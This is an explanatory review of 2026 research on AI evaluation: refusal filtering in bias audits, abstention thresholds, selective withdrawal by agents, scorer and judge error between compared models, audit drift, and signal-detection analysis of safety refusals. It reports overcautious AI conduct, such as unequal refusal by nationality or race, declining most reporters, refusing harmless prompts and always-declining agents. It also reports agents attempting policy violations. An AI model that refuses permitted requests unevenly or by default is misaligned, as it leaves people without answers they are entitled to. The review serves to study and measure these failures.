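Many bias audits delete refusals before scoring. A two-line apology contains little for a bias instrument to measure, but Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, examined what this deletion removes. They gave three small open models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. One set asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting the person a room, and the other asked what action to take, for example on housing assistance. Each set had 60 prompts in two versions, which gave 360 responses from the three models.

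Gemma 3 and Mistral never refused. In the first set, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 times on North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 on American ones, a ratio of 2.15. In the second set, it refused 58 and 33 times, a ratio of 1.76. A standard filter deletes all 154 refusals before any instrument runs, which removes the disparity in who gets an answer from the data.

The filter's original search pattern looked for "can't" with a straight apostrophe. Twenty of Llama's refusals of North Korean prompts in the second set used a curly one, so the filter treated them as ordinary answers. Before Kashif and colleagues fixed the pattern, the measured refusal ratio in that set was 1.15.

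Next they put the refusals back and ran seven instruments on everything: two word lists, a trained toxicity classifier and four language models acting as judges. Most of the bias ratios fell or stayed the same, and the reason is arithmetic. For group $g$, let $r_g$ be the share of responses that are refusals, $s_g$ the average bias score of the completed answers, and $\rho$ the average score that the instrument gives to a refusal. With refusals included, the group's average is

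$$\bar{s}_g = (1 - r_g)\,s_g + r_g\,\rho$$

A polite refusal contains almost nothing that these instruments score as bias, so $\rho$ is close to zero for most of the instruments that can distinguish between responses. Each refusal then lowers its group's average score, and the group with more refusals appears to face less bias.

The word list Bias-Lexicon illustrates this on the first set. Among completed answers, its average score for North Korean prompts was 2.16 times that for American ones. Across the three models, 137 of 180 North Korean responses and 160 of 180 American ones were completed. If every refusal scored zero, including refusals in the averages would multiply the ratio by 137/160, lowering it to 1.85. The measured ratio with refusals included was slightly higher, at 1.95, because one of the 63 refusals contained a listed term.

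The ratio for HurtLex, a list of hateful and hurtful words, rose instead, from 0.79 to 1.18 in the first set and from 0.92 to 1.50 in the second. Kashif and colleagues traced the rise to a single entry. The software splits "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on the list, so every refusal contains a match. Because the score is adjusted for length, one match in a short refusal raises it a lot. Without that entry, the ratios were 0.77 and 0.97. An auditor who saw only the original rise might have concluded that HurtLex detects unequal service.

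The two Gemma judges flagged most responses of any kind, so their ratios stayed near 1. The Llama judge flagged 14% of the refusals in the first set and 9% in the second, while the Mistral judge flagged one refusal in total. Restoring refusals lowered the Llama judge's ratio from 2.38 to 2.03 in the first set.

### What an instrument can find by reading one response at a time

Kashif and colleagues argue that a better instrument would not have helped, because a refusal disparity is a relationship between two sets of responses and each instrument evaluates one response at a time. In their view, even a judge that was correct about every response would miss the disparity.

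But every disparity is a relationship between two sets of responses, including those that the instruments did find. The Llama judge read completed answers one at a time, yet it flagged those about North Koreans at 2.38 times the rate of those about Americans. The comparison was made afterwards, when the researchers sorted the flags by nationality. The same approach works for refusals, provided the instrument labels each response as a refusal or not. The difference between Llama's refusal rates for the two groups is then

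$$r_{NK} - r_{US} = \frac{43}{60} - \frac{20}{60} \approx 38 \text{ percentage points}$$

The search pattern that deletes refusals already detects them. The seven bias instruments failed because none has a label for refusal. A judge with that label would be enough if the audit then compared the groups.

Kashif and colleagues come close to this point when they distinguish what an instrument can detect from what an audit can detect. Their argument does hold for the narrower question of whether a particular refusal is an instance of unequal treatment. In 10 of the 17 refusals the Llama judge flagged, its explanation named the refusal itself as the harm, but it gave the same reason for refusals of American prompts. The judge had no way to determine which group the model refused more often.

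They propose a *two-channel audit*, which reports each group's refusal rate beside the content bias among its completed answers. They would also record replies that open with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answer. In the first set, 28 of 160 completed American answers did this, against 8 of 137 North Korean ones, so hedging and refusal mainly affected different groups.

The second channel needs care because the completed answers may concern easier or less sensitive situations. In the first set, Llama completed 40 answers to American prompts and 17 to North Korean ones. Faithfulness tests that keep only correct answers have the same selection problem. Reporting the refusal rates alerts readers to the problem but does not correct it.

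The study provides only limited evidence about models in general. One small model produced all the refusals, a single person coded them, and North Korean prompts may trigger caution about sanctions as well as bias against a nationality. These limits make it hard to judge how common or serious the disparity is, but the study still shows that a filter can remove it.

### When declining and trusting pull in opposite directions

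There is evidence of a similar disparity in leading models. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic a game with two urns, one holding mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model sees one chip drawn from an urn, receives another participant's report of the colour of a second chip from the same urn, and has to judge which urn it is. Before combining the evidence, it states its estimate of the reporter's reliability. The report is truthful 80% of the time, but the model isn't told this. Only the description of the reporter changes between sessions.

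A report with a stated reliability of one half is uninformative because it is equally likely from either urn. Arnold and colleagues count giving this value as declining to assess the reporter, although a model that judged someone no better than a coin flip would get the same label. The widest gap was in one model configuration, which declined in 46% of sessions with a reporter described as Black and 9% of sessions with one described as white. When models did assess the reporter, however, they trusted the one described as Black slightly more.

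The two effects can cancel. Let $\pi(m)$ be the share of sessions in which the model declines a reporter with description $m$, and $d(m)$ the average reliability it assigns otherwise. The overall average is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{q} \mid m] = (1-\pi(m))\,d(m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\pi(m)$$

Suppose a model declines to use group B's reports in 40% of sessions and assigns them a reliability of 0.80 in the rest, while it declines to use group W's reports in 10% and assigns them 0.70 in the rest. If a decline counts as 0.5, the overall average is 0.68 for both groups. An audit of average trust would show no difference, and an audit that drops the declines would show that the model favours B. Neither audit would show that the model ignores B's reports four times as often as W's.

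The simplest instructions made the problem worse. Warning models that reports are sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled the decline rate. Telling them to treat the description as irrelevant led them to decline most reporters, including those with no description. A model that declined every reporter would show no gap between groups, even though it would get no information from any of them.

Other researchers try to suppress or avoid refusals. *Silenced Biases* (2025) argues that question-and-answer fairness tests can make a model falsely appear fair because they accept refusals, and it suppresses refusal by altering the model's internal activations. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) supplies a picture as information about the user and pairs it with prompts unrelated to the person, such as a request for a story. In a sample of 300 prompts, no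 model refused any. Both methods can reveal bias that refusals would otherwise hide. But they measure how the model behaves when it answers, so an audit of who gets an answer in ordinary use still has to count refusals.

### Is a model that declines to choose unbiased?

A model seems fair if it declines to say whether a school should hire Mary or James when it is told nothing else about them. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested whether declining to answer is a good guide to a model's preferences. They had open models choose between two groups or two stereotype-related options, then repeated the tests with "Prefer not to answer" as a third option.

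Their measure is the parity gap, the share of definite choices for one side minus the share for the other, averaged over the test's contexts. It is 0 for an even split and 100 points if the model always favours the same side. In one test, the model reads a toxic sentence and says whether a man or a woman more likely wrote it. When given the third option, Qwen3.5-27B declined 84% of the time, more than any of the other nine models in the main comparison, but its parity gap was 63.2 points, up from 44.8 when it had to choose. The model gpt-oss-120b declined 48% of the time and had a gap of 99.8 points.

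On BBQ, Qwen2.5-32B declined 99.7% of the time and its gap fell from 6.2 points to 0.4, but the scoring rule makes such a fall likely whatever the model's preferences are. If a model gives only neutral replies in a context, Marcuzzi and colleagues score that context as an even split. Suppose a model declines in nine contexts out of ten and always picks the stereotype in the tenth. Its parity gap is 10 points, although every definite choice it made followed the stereotype. A near-zero gap is therefore weak evidence about the few choices that remain.

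Marcuzzi and colleagues also ranked 19 models, once by how often they declined and once by their parity gaps. When the models were given two options side by side, the two rankings were essentially unrelated on BBQ and on a test of who should receive some benefit, with Kendall correlations of −0.09 and 0.07 (1 would mean identical rankings). In the other eight comparisons, which include tests with questions about one option at a time, the correlations were statistically significant and ranged from 0.34 to 0.55, so the paper's description of a severe lack of correlation is too strong for the results as a whole. Scoring all-neutral contexts as even may account for part of the agreement in those eight comparisons.

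When a neutral answer is allowed, a model that nearly always declines to choose will give users fewer stereotyped answers, which is a real benefit. But its abstention rate is poor evidence of which side it would favour if a product required it to choose.

### Abstaining without following the threshold

People may also read abstention as a sign that a model can estimate its own chance of being correct. A scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed offers a way to test this ability. The prompt states a threshold $t$, and the model scores 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and $t$ for abstaining. If its probability of being correct is $p$, answering scores $p$ on average, so it should answer only when $p > t$. A model that does this should never answer more questions when $t$ is raised.

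Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 saved versions of four small open models, taken from different stages of their training. Some prompts included an extra line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The average abstention rates on 500 short factual questions were:

| Prompt | No scoring rule | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.75$ | $t = 0.9$ |
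|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention by about 70 points. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention slightly, by 0.8 points with the line and 5.5 points without it. An evaluator who tried only the prompt with the line at 0.75 would see 91% abstention and might take it for caution in response to a strict rule, even though the models abstained about as much under a lenient one.

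Individual decisions give stronger evidence. Without the line, a model sometimes declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a higher one. This happened on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40.1% for one version. No fixed estimate of the chance of being correct can justify both decisions, although the stated threshold might change that estimate.

The flat rates with the line are harder to interpret. A model that estimates its chance of being right at below 50% on almost every question should abstain at all these thresholds. The final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at 0.5, and when Moon's prompts didn't allow abstaining, it got only 32% of those right. Rates above 90% also have little room to rise. But four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and raising the threshold increased their rates by at most 3.4 percentage points.

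Moon tested open models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest systems. In Kalai and colleagues' tests, four frontier models did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored worse than if they had always abstained.

Even the abstention rate depends on how abstentions are counted. Without the extra line, 12.7% of replies declared an abstention in their first sentence. The language model grading the replies classified another 7.7% as abstentions without such a declaration. For one reasoning model, the two ways of counting gave 20% and 1%. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond consistently to the threshold, and which questions it answers.

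### Withdrawing from the right actions

Sometimes a task requires withdrawal. For example, an agent that has prepared several purchases should stop one if the supplier's certificate turns out to be invalid, and carry on with the rest. *NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026) calls this *selective withdrawal*. The agent suspends the actions that have lost their support, preserves the unaffected ones, and resumes the suspended ones only after a sufficient repair.

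In one of Abouzahra's examples, action A needs evidence $p$, action B can use either $p$ or an independent source $q$, and action C relies on neither. If $p$ turns out to be false, the agent should withdraw A and keep B and C, a withdrawal rate of one in three. An agent that withdrew C and kept A and B would have the same rate but be wrong about both A and C. An agent that withdrew all three would avoid acting on false evidence but would also abandon two actions it should have kept.

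The benchmark scores withdrawals on *recall*, the share of newly blocked actions that the agent withdraws, and *precision*, the share of its withdrawals that apply to actions that should stop. It also records attempted violations and the value of the work completed. A scripted agent that always declined caused no unsafe executions, but it matched the correct policy in none of 30 scenarios.

Three small open models gave these results on the 150 validation scenarios, in which events newly blocked 372 actions:

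| Model | Scenarios with an attempted violation | Average task value | Correct withdrawals | Wrong withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.3% | 2.49 | 17 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.3% | 1.63 | 15 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.7% | 2.68 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-7B is clearly the best of the three on violations alone, but it also completed the least useful work and withdrew only 15 of the 372 blocked actions (4% recall). Its 94% precision looks excellent because it withdrew so rarely.

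The 4% recall figure understates how often Qwen2.5-7B held back. The model often chose "verify" or "decline" where the policy called for "withdraw", and recall counts these choices as misses even though they also keep the agent from acting on a false premise. This doesn't account for all the misses, since the model still proposed actions again 110 times after the support for them was gone.

Another part of the benchmark contained 34 actions that, like action B, lost one source of support but still had another. None of the three models wrongly withdrew any of them, but this is unimpressive because their recall on the actions in that part that should stop was at most 6%. Abouzahra then fine-tuned the smallest model on examples where no other support remained, and it wrongly withdrew 26 of the 34. A version whose training included examples with remaining support withdrew none of them, and its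 recall was 86%.

These scenarios list every dependency, whereas an agent in ordinary use would also have to work out which actions depend on the failed premise. Some of the baseline models' errors may come from trouble with the long instructions or the output format.

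## Differences between models when the scorer looks accurate

The comparisons so far have mostly assumed that the labels are correct. Researchers usually defend the scorer that produces the labels with a single figure, such as its accuracy on responses pooled from every model or condition. A scorer can do well on that figure and still badly distort the measured difference between two models.

An *arm* is one side of a comparison, such as a model, a group of users or a version of the prompt. Suppose arms A and B each contain 100 responses, 50 of which are true successes. The scorer labels everything in A correctly. In B it passes all 50 successes, but also 20 of the 50 failures. It is 90% accurate overall, with 180 of 200 responses labeled correctly, but its labels give a success rate of 50% for A and 70% for B, when the true rate is 50% for both.

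A standard 95% interval for this difference runs from about 7 to 33 points, so the result would look statistically significant. Collecting more responses would only narrow the interval around 20 points.

In general, let $p_j$ be the true success rate in arm $j$, $\alpha_j$ the share of failures that the scorer wrongly passes, and $\beta_j$ the share of successes that it wrongly fails. Its net error in that arm is

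$$b_j = \alpha_j(1-p_j) - \beta_j\,p_j$$

and the observed difference is

$$\tilde{p}_B - \tilde{p}_A = (p_B - p_A) + (b_B - b_A)$$

In the example $b_A$ is 0 and $b_B$ is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 points.

Overall accuracy only loosely limits $b_B - b_A$. If 10 of the 20 false passes had been in A and 10 in B, the scorer would still be 90% accurate, but it would correctly report no difference. When the arms are equal in size and the overall error rate is $e$, the reported difference can be off by up to $2e$ in either direction. A scorer that is 97% accurate could therefore shift the difference by 6 points, which is enough to reverse a 5-point lead.

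Scorer error distorts a comparison between models when the scorer's net error differs between them. Pooled accuracy also does not measure what the audit asks about, because it measures only how often the scorer is right across the whole sample.

### When a judge puts the wrong model ahead

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, using two larger models as judges. On biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but one judge's labels put it 12.7 points lower and the other's 11.5 points lower. Both 95% intervals excluded zero. On mathematics, the two models were practically tied, but the judges' labels put Qwen ahead by 4.6 and 3.8 points.

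The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's biology answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures this with Youden's $J$, which adds the judge's *sensitivity* (the share of right answers it passes) to its *specificity* (the share of wrong answers it fails) and subtracts 1. A perfect judge has a $J$ of 1, and one that guesses at random has a $J$ of 0. One judge had a $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, and the other had 0.53 and 0.18.

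*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula that recovers the true accuracy from the raw score if an auditor knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity. But when Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, the biology estimates got worse, with Gemma now 33.0 and 21.8 points behind. A different correction, which used labelled answers from each model separately, put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points, roughly three times its true lead.

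A judge's errors can depend on which model it is scoring, because the two may share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer. They therefore tend to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider or family, and to underrate more accurate ones. But one of Fiedler's judges, Gemma 4 31B, underrated Gemma 3 on biology, even though both belong to the Gemma family.

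### Validating one comparison at a time

The arms can also be prompts given to the same models. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models 180 questions about invented cities, films and scientists, under six prompt conditions. Some conditions pressured the model, for example by insisting that an invented film exists. An automatic scorer labelled whether each response made an unsupported claim about the invented thing. It applied fixed rules first and sent ambiguous responses to a judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

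Crayton checked these labels against those of another language model, Mistral Large 3, and used a third model as a second rater. No person labelled any responses, so "error" here means disagreement with the main rater.

In a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer agreed with the rater 92.4% of the time and had an F1 of 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% in one condition to 33.3% in another. In the condition with the highest false-positive rate, the rater found 27 unsupported claims in 48 responses and the scorer found 34. In the condition with the lowest, the rater found 10 and the scorer found 8. The gap in the rate of unsupported claims between these two conditions is therefore 35 percentage points by the rater's labels and 54 by the scorer's. These samples are small, and a test across all six conditions did not rule out equal false-positive rates.

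A stronger check compares the two sets of labels on matched cases. Crayton took 300 combinations of a model and a question and ran each with four follow-up prompts. The neutral prompt asks the model to reconsider. The certainty prompt expresses confidence in the model's knowledge. The confidence prompt also states that the thing exists and requests an answer without hedging, while the assumption prompt tells the model to assume that it exists and answer directly. The differences in the rate of unsupported claims, in percentage points, were:

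| Comparison | Scorer | Main rater (95% interval) | Second rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty minus neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 (−3.2 to +7.8) | +2.3 |
| Confidence minus neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 (+2.1 to +11.8) | +10.7 |
| Confidence minus assumption | −16.3 | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) | −19.0 |

The scorer overstated the effect of the certainty prompt by 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8), and correcting for this removed most of the apparent effect. The same scorer was almost exactly right about the comparison between confidence and assumption. No comparison changed direction, but calling the scorer accurate or inaccurate overall would have been wrong for at least one row of the table.

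The raters' figures are also uncertain. The two raters disagreed on 57 of the 1,200 responses, and changing seven of the main rater's labels could reduce the certainty effect to zero. Crayton also tried correcting the confidence-minus-neutral difference with error rates from the balanced sample. The corrected difference was +3.2 points, but its interval was wide, from −14.6 to +19.7, because 48 responses per condition are too few to estimate the error rates well.

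Better labels don't make every comparison valid. One of the six original conditions allowed the model to answer hypothetically, so a model that described an invented film may have been following instructions. The rater's labels gave a 15-point difference between this condition and a pressure prompt, but Crayton declined to report it as an effect of pressure. The problem with this comparison is a score-object mismatch, not scorer error. The assumption prompt in the table has a similar weakness.

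### Responses sent to a fallback judge

A scorer with two stages can create a false difference even if neither stage treats the arms differently. Let $q_j$ be the share of responses in arm $j$ that go to the fallback judge, $e_{j1}$ the net error on those responses, and $e_{j0}$ the net error on the rest. Then

$$b_j = q_j\,e_{j1} + (1-q_j)\,e_{j0}$$

Suppose the fixed rules have no net error and the fallback judge overcounts by 20 points for both models, A and B. If 10% of A's responses and 50% of B's go to the fallback judge, the net errors are 2 and 10 points. The scorer then adds 8 points to B's score minus A's, only because B's responses are ambiguous more often.

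Crayton examined the two stages in a separate sample of 550 responses, chosen to include many difficult ones. The fallback judge handled 48% of the sample, with an F1 of 0.545, compared with 0.762 for the rules alone. The fallback judge received the harder responses, so its lower F1 does not show that it is the worse scorer.

The error counts are more informative than the F1 scores. The rules counted 11 more unsupported claims than the rater did in 286 responses, and the fallback judge counted 17 fewer in 264. These errors partly cancelled, so the combined count was only 6 below the rater's across all 550 responses. If ordinary responses followed the same pattern, a prompt that produced more ambiguous replies would send more of them to the fallback judge and so would seem to produce fewer unsupported claims. Crayton recommends publishing the error counts and the share of responses sent to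 the fallback judge for each condition.

### Net change and gross change

Errors in opposite directions cancel in a total, and so do opposite changes between two runs of a test. Suppose $g$ of $n$ responses go from fail to pass and $l$ go from pass to fail. The score moves by the *net change*, $(g-l)/n$, while the share of responses with a new label is the *gross change*, $(g+l)/n$. With 30 gains and 28 losses in 100 responses, the score rises by 2 points although 58% of the labels changed. The size of the net change is only a lower bound on the gross change.

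The Arena-Hard experiment in *Behind Aggregate Scores* measures both. It keeps the answers fixed and varies only the judge. The judge compares GPT-4.1 mini's answers with o3-mini's on 500 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders, and the average of its two verdicts determines whether the prompt counts as a win, a loss or a tie. Switching the judge from GPT-4.1 to Gemini moved the total by 0.18 points out of 100 but changed 38.3% of outcomes. That is 19.0 percentage points more than when GPT-4.1 judged the same answers twice with the same instructions.

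Without this baseline, a reader would attribute all 38.3% to the switch to Gemini. Models accessed over the internet can give different verdicts on identical input, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness. In a later set of three unchanged runs with GPT-4.1, 21.2% of prompts on average changed outcome from one run to another. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini, so 105 prompts changed in total but the net change was only 7.

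The baseline for the Gemini comparison is imperfect. GPT-4.1's two runs were about three months apart and used a model name that was not tied to a fixed version, so the model itself may have changed. Gemini judged the prompts only once, so its own consistency is unknown, which could matter a great deal. When GPT-4.1 had to return a label without reasoning, only 5.6% of outcomes changed between runs, but 41.6% differed from those under the standard instructions. That 41.6% exceeds the baseline by 20.5 points if the baseline is the disagreement between runs under the standard instructions, and by 36.0 points if it is the disagreement between label-only runs.

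A rerun also doesn't show which verdict is right. One Arena-Hard prompt is a programming problem with three worked examples. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three, and o3-mini's passed them all. GPT-4.1 still judged the failing program a decisive winner, then reversed that verdict in the repeat run.

### When the audited model is no longer the one in use

An audit describes the model as it was on the day of the test, but users may later get a changed version or a successor. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated one fairness audit over 13 months to see how long audit results last. Each model read a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles differed only in the founder's name and pronouns, which signalled gender and origin, and in whether the university was elite. One run on one pitch used 216 profiles 25 times each.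 Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and the models available then in September and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in all.

Within a year, Google and Mistral had retired their models, and DeepSeek's was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated version name, and a joint test of nine effects gave evidence that its pattern of biases had changed (p = 0.005). When Facchini treated the 36 founder names as the sample, no single effect remained significant after correction for multiple tests, so the evidence doesn't show which effect changed.

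GPT-4.1's premium for elite education fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations over the year, and was 0.38 in a repeat five weeks later. The repeat serves the same purpose as the unchanged runs on Arena-Hard. For elite education, the change over the year was about ten times the change over five weeks. But for three of the other effects, the change over the year was less than twice the change over five weeks, so it could be ordinary variation between runs.

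The prompts were identical in both years, so they cannot explain the change. But the 2025 records do not name the model that actually answered, and Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI changed how it served GPT-4.1 or replaced the model behind the name.

Each provider's newer model also differed from its predecessor on the nine effects taken together. The extra investment that founders with an elite education received, counting a rejection as zero euros, was:

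| Provider | 2025 model, standard deviations | 2025 model, euros | 2026 successor, standard deviations | 2026 successor, euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.47 | 16,950 | 0.34 | 24,987 |
| Google | 0.42 | 32,141 | 0.41 | 21,051 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 31,421 | 0.77 | 75,055 |
| Mistral | 0.23 | 24,084 | 0.51 | 19,691 |

DeepSeek's bias toward elite founders shifted from how much funding they received to whether they received any. Their advantage in the chance of funding rose from 7 to 33 percentage points, while their advantage in the amount received among funded founders fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at funded founders would have reported an improvement.

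The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs on the original pitch, across five providers. A claim that these models favour elite founders would therefore have stayed true throughout the 13 months, although a figure for any one model would not have. Facchini argues only that the premium is large enough to track, not that it is unfair. The results come from one task, and Facchini developed the hypotheses about change over time after collecting most of the relevant data.

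An organisation that uses a model may not notice when its audit goes out of date. Google stated in its changelog on 8 October 2026 that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the responses do not show this. Providers' stated notice periods for retiring a model range from none to six months. In the two cases Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice, although their policies stated six. Facchini recommends repeating the audit whenever the model changes and recording which model produced each response.

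### When only the ranking matters

A scorer that makes many mistakes can still rank models correctly, provided its error rates are the same for every model. If it marks a fraction $\alpha$ of failures as successes and a fraction $\beta$ of successes as failures, a model with true success rate $p$ has a reported rate of $\alpha + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,p$. This rises with $p$ as long as $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1, so the models stay in the same order, but the gaps between them shrink. If the scorer gets 10% of successes and 10% of failures wrong, a true gap of 5 points becomes 4 and takes more data to detect.

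A judge can rank two models in the wrong order if its error rates differ slightly between them. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives the example of a judge that passes 90% of good outputs from the old version of a product and 87% of those from the new one, and correctly fails 95% of bad outputs from both. If the true pass rate is 63% for the old version and 65% for the new one, the judge passes 58.55% of the old version's outputs and 58.3% of the new version's, so the better version appears slightly worse.

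If gains and losses cancel, the number of changed verdicts doesn't matter for a ranking, so the switch to Gemini would hardly have affected the comparison of GPT-4.1 mini with o3-mini. But the changes do matter to anyone who uses the individual verdicts, for instance as training data or to flag responses for safety review. Small net changes can still reorder a crowded leaderboard. In the three unchanged runs reported in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, GPT-4.1 mini moved from 11th to 7th and back to 11th out of 28 models, because several of its neighbours were within about two points.

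A ranking of models, like a single figure, can go out of date. In Facchini's results, OpenAI's 2025 model had the largest elite premium of the four providers' models, measured in standard deviations, but its 2026 successor had the smallest. The ranking also depends on the unit, because converting to standard deviations divides each model's premium by the spread of its own investments. In euros, OpenAI's 2025 model had the smallest premium of the four.

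## Scores that track a different trait from the one they name

An evaluation score, such as refusal rate, can measure a different trait from the one its name suggests, even if the evaluator chooses representative prompts, labels every response correctly and scores all models the same way.

### Refusing more, or telling requests apart

A model may refuse more harmful prompts because it has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it has become more likely to refuse any request. A higher refusal rate on harmful prompts therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is safer, though people often read it that way. Signal detection theory, a method used in psychology, separates the two causes.

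Let $H$ be the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses, and $F$ the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. The function $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The first quantity, *discriminability*, is 0 if the model refuses both kinds of prompt equally often and grows as the two rates move apart. The second, the *criterion*, is low for a model that refuses readily and high for one that seldom refuses.

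Suppose half the prompts in a test are harmful. One model refuses 84% of the harmful prompts and 16% of the harmless ones, and another refuses 50% of each. Both refuse 50% overall and have the same response bias ($c = 0$), but sensitivity ($d'$) is about 2 for the first model and 0 for the second. The overall refusal rate doesn't show that the first model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones fairly well while the second does no better than chance.

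A test with only harmful prompts avoids that problem, but it can't distinguish a rise in $d'$ from a fall in $c$. Rearranging the definitions gives $z(H) = d'/2 - c$, so either change raises $H$. For a model with $d' = 2$, lowering $c$ from 0.5 to −0.5 raises refusals of harmful prompts from 69% to 93%. Refusals of harmless prompts also rise, from 7% to 31%, but a test without harmless prompts wouldn't show this.

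*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) uses these measures to study system prompts, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. Its 72 prompts are of eight kinds, which tell the model, for example, to answer directly, to refuse unsafe requests or to clarify unclear ones. Each kind comes in vague wording, explicit wording, and explicit wording with a rule for uncertain cases. Ten open models answered 850 requests, 600 of them harmful, under these prompts, and three frontier models answered much smaller samples.

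The prompts mainly changed the criterion. It averaged 0.55 under prompts that favoured answering and 0.30 under prompts that favoured refusing, and the difference had the same direction in all 13 models. Discriminability ($d'$) changed less, and its changes were less consistent. Its mean was 2.46 under prompts that favoured answering and 2.25 under prompts that told the model to rely on evidence. More explicit wording with a fallback rule lowered the mean criterion from 0.51 to 0.36, while mean $d'$ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

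For a model with a $d'$ of 2.4, which is about the average, switching from the answering prompts to the refusing prompts would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82%, and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. A developer may well want that trade. But an auditor who tested only harmful requests and reported that the model had become better at recognising harm would be wrong.

Even $d'$ measures recognition of harm only imperfectly. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted only outright refusals, so a reply that declined a harmful request and offered a safe alternative counted as a non-refusal. A model that recognised every harmful request but redirected half of them would get a lower $d'$ than one that refused them all. As with soft withdrawal, such replies are hard to label. A human rater put 27 replies in this category, and the automatic judge agreed on only five.

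$d'$ varied much more between models than between prompts, from 0.98 for a DeepSeek model to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These values are a poor basis for ranking models, because $d'$ depends on how difficult the requests are, and the frontier models answered only 28 to 30 of the requests in this analysis, of which at most ten were harmful. The finding about system prompts is stronger, because their effect on the criterion was still larger than their effect on $d'$ when the analysis covered the same 28 requests for every model.

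### A high score for always answering "unsafe"

A safety score can also fail to separate discernment from readiness when the model acts as the judge. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited four safety benchmarks for AI agents (models that act by using tools). They reran the benchmarks with the official code on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025.

In one of these benchmarks, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides whether each record is unsafe. The headline metric is F1, which combines recall (the share of unsafe records that the model flags) with precision (the share of its flags that are correct). If a share $\pi$ of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of $\pi$, so

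$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In R-Judge, $\pi$ is 0.527, which gives the program an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable output scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. OpenAI's o3-mini labeled 97% of the safe records correctly, more than any other model, but its F1 was only 0.702 because it missed more of the unsafe ones.

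F1 doesn't directly count the safe records a model correctly passes. Balanced accuracy does, because it averages the model's accuracy on safe records with its accuracy on unsafe ones, so a program that always answers "unsafe" scores only 0.5.

### Safety or general capability

A safety score may also reflect a model's general capability. Wang and colleagues measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, two tests of academic knowledge and reasoning, and calculated rank correlations between the scores.

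R-Judge's correlation with MMLU depended on the metric used to score the same verdicts. Across 20 models, the correlation was 0.76 for F1 and 0.71 for balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 for specificity, the share of safe records that the model calls safe. A model that called every record safe would get perfect specificity, so the low correlation doesn't make specificity a purer measure of safety.

In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, a lack of capability can look like safety. The safety score is 1 minus the average share of each task's grading criteria that the agent meets. An agent that attempts a harmful task and fails therefore gets the same credit as one that refuses. The small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks and one of the lowest GPQA scores. The audit does not show how much of Llama's safety score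 came from failed attempts.

Failed attempts do not seem to be the main explanation across the models as a whole. After adjustment for the capability tests, AgentHarm scores correlated with resistance to jailbreaks at 0.72 across 19 models (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). The correlation was 0.67 when Wang and colleagues replaced the AgentHarm score with the rate at which agents refused its tasks. Since the jailbreak test also measures compliance with harmful requests, these results support reading AgentHarm as a measure of that compliance rather than of safety in general.

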